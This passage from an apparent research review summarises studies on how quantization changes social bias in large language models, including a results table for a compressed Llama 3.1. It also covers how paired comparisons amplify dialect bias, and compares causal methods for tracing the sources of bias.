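In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compressed ten models in five ways and compared 5.1 million answers. Storing weights in four bits changed four to six times as many behaviours as storing them in eight. Bias increased by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. Larger models were not consistently safer.

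Quantization seems to change answers partly because models are uncertain. If a model gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49%, a tiny change in its weights can make the second answer more likely. Hua and colleagues tested this by training models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more answers then changed. The changes went in both directions about equally often, so quantization seems to act more like random noise than a new systematic bias.

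*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* shows how noise can make a model look fairer, in its results for a version of Llama 3.1 with weights compressed to three bits.

| Test | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (50% is neutral) | 73.4% | 66.7% |
| Stereotyped answers when the question gives too little information (0 is best) | 3.8 | 13.0 |
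| Accuracy on MMLU | 63.1% | 42.6% |

Bias appears lower on the first test and higher on the second. The compressed model assigned lower probabilities to both stereotyped and other sentences, so its weaker preference for stereotyped ones probably reflects poorer language modeling rather than fairness. The two quantization studies reached different conclusions about whether effects differ between groups. *How Quantization Shapes Bias* found that most effects were similar across groups, perhaps because it tested only four models and three categories (gender, race and religion).

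How people use a model can also affect how much bias it shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets either separately or in pairs, and found more dialect bias in the paired ratings. An employer who asks a model to choose between two applicants may therefore get a more biased result than one who asks the same model to score each applicant alone.

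### Kinds of causal evidence

Researchers disagree about the sources of bias partly because their methods measure different things. The methods work best together. For example, anyone who retrains a model on altered data also needs to repeat the training with several random seeds to tell whether the effect is larger than chance.

| Method | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
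| Correlation with the training text | Thaler and colleagues on gender and jobs | Whether a model's biases match patterns in its text | Whether removing those patterns would remove the bias |
| Changing the seed | Itzhak and colleagues, with three runs for each combination | How much a bias varies by chance | What causes the part that stays the same |
| Retraining on altered data | The Pythia experiment that replaced masculine pronouns | Whether that change to the text affects the bias | Whether the original bias had other causes too, or whether other models would respond alike |
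| Swapping the tuning data | Itzhak and colleagues, with OLMo and T5 | Whether a bias depends more on the original model or on the tuning data | Which part of the original model's text, design or training is responsible |
| Changing a model's internal activations | The activation patching by Yahia and colleagues | Which internal states contribute to a biased output | How training produced those states |
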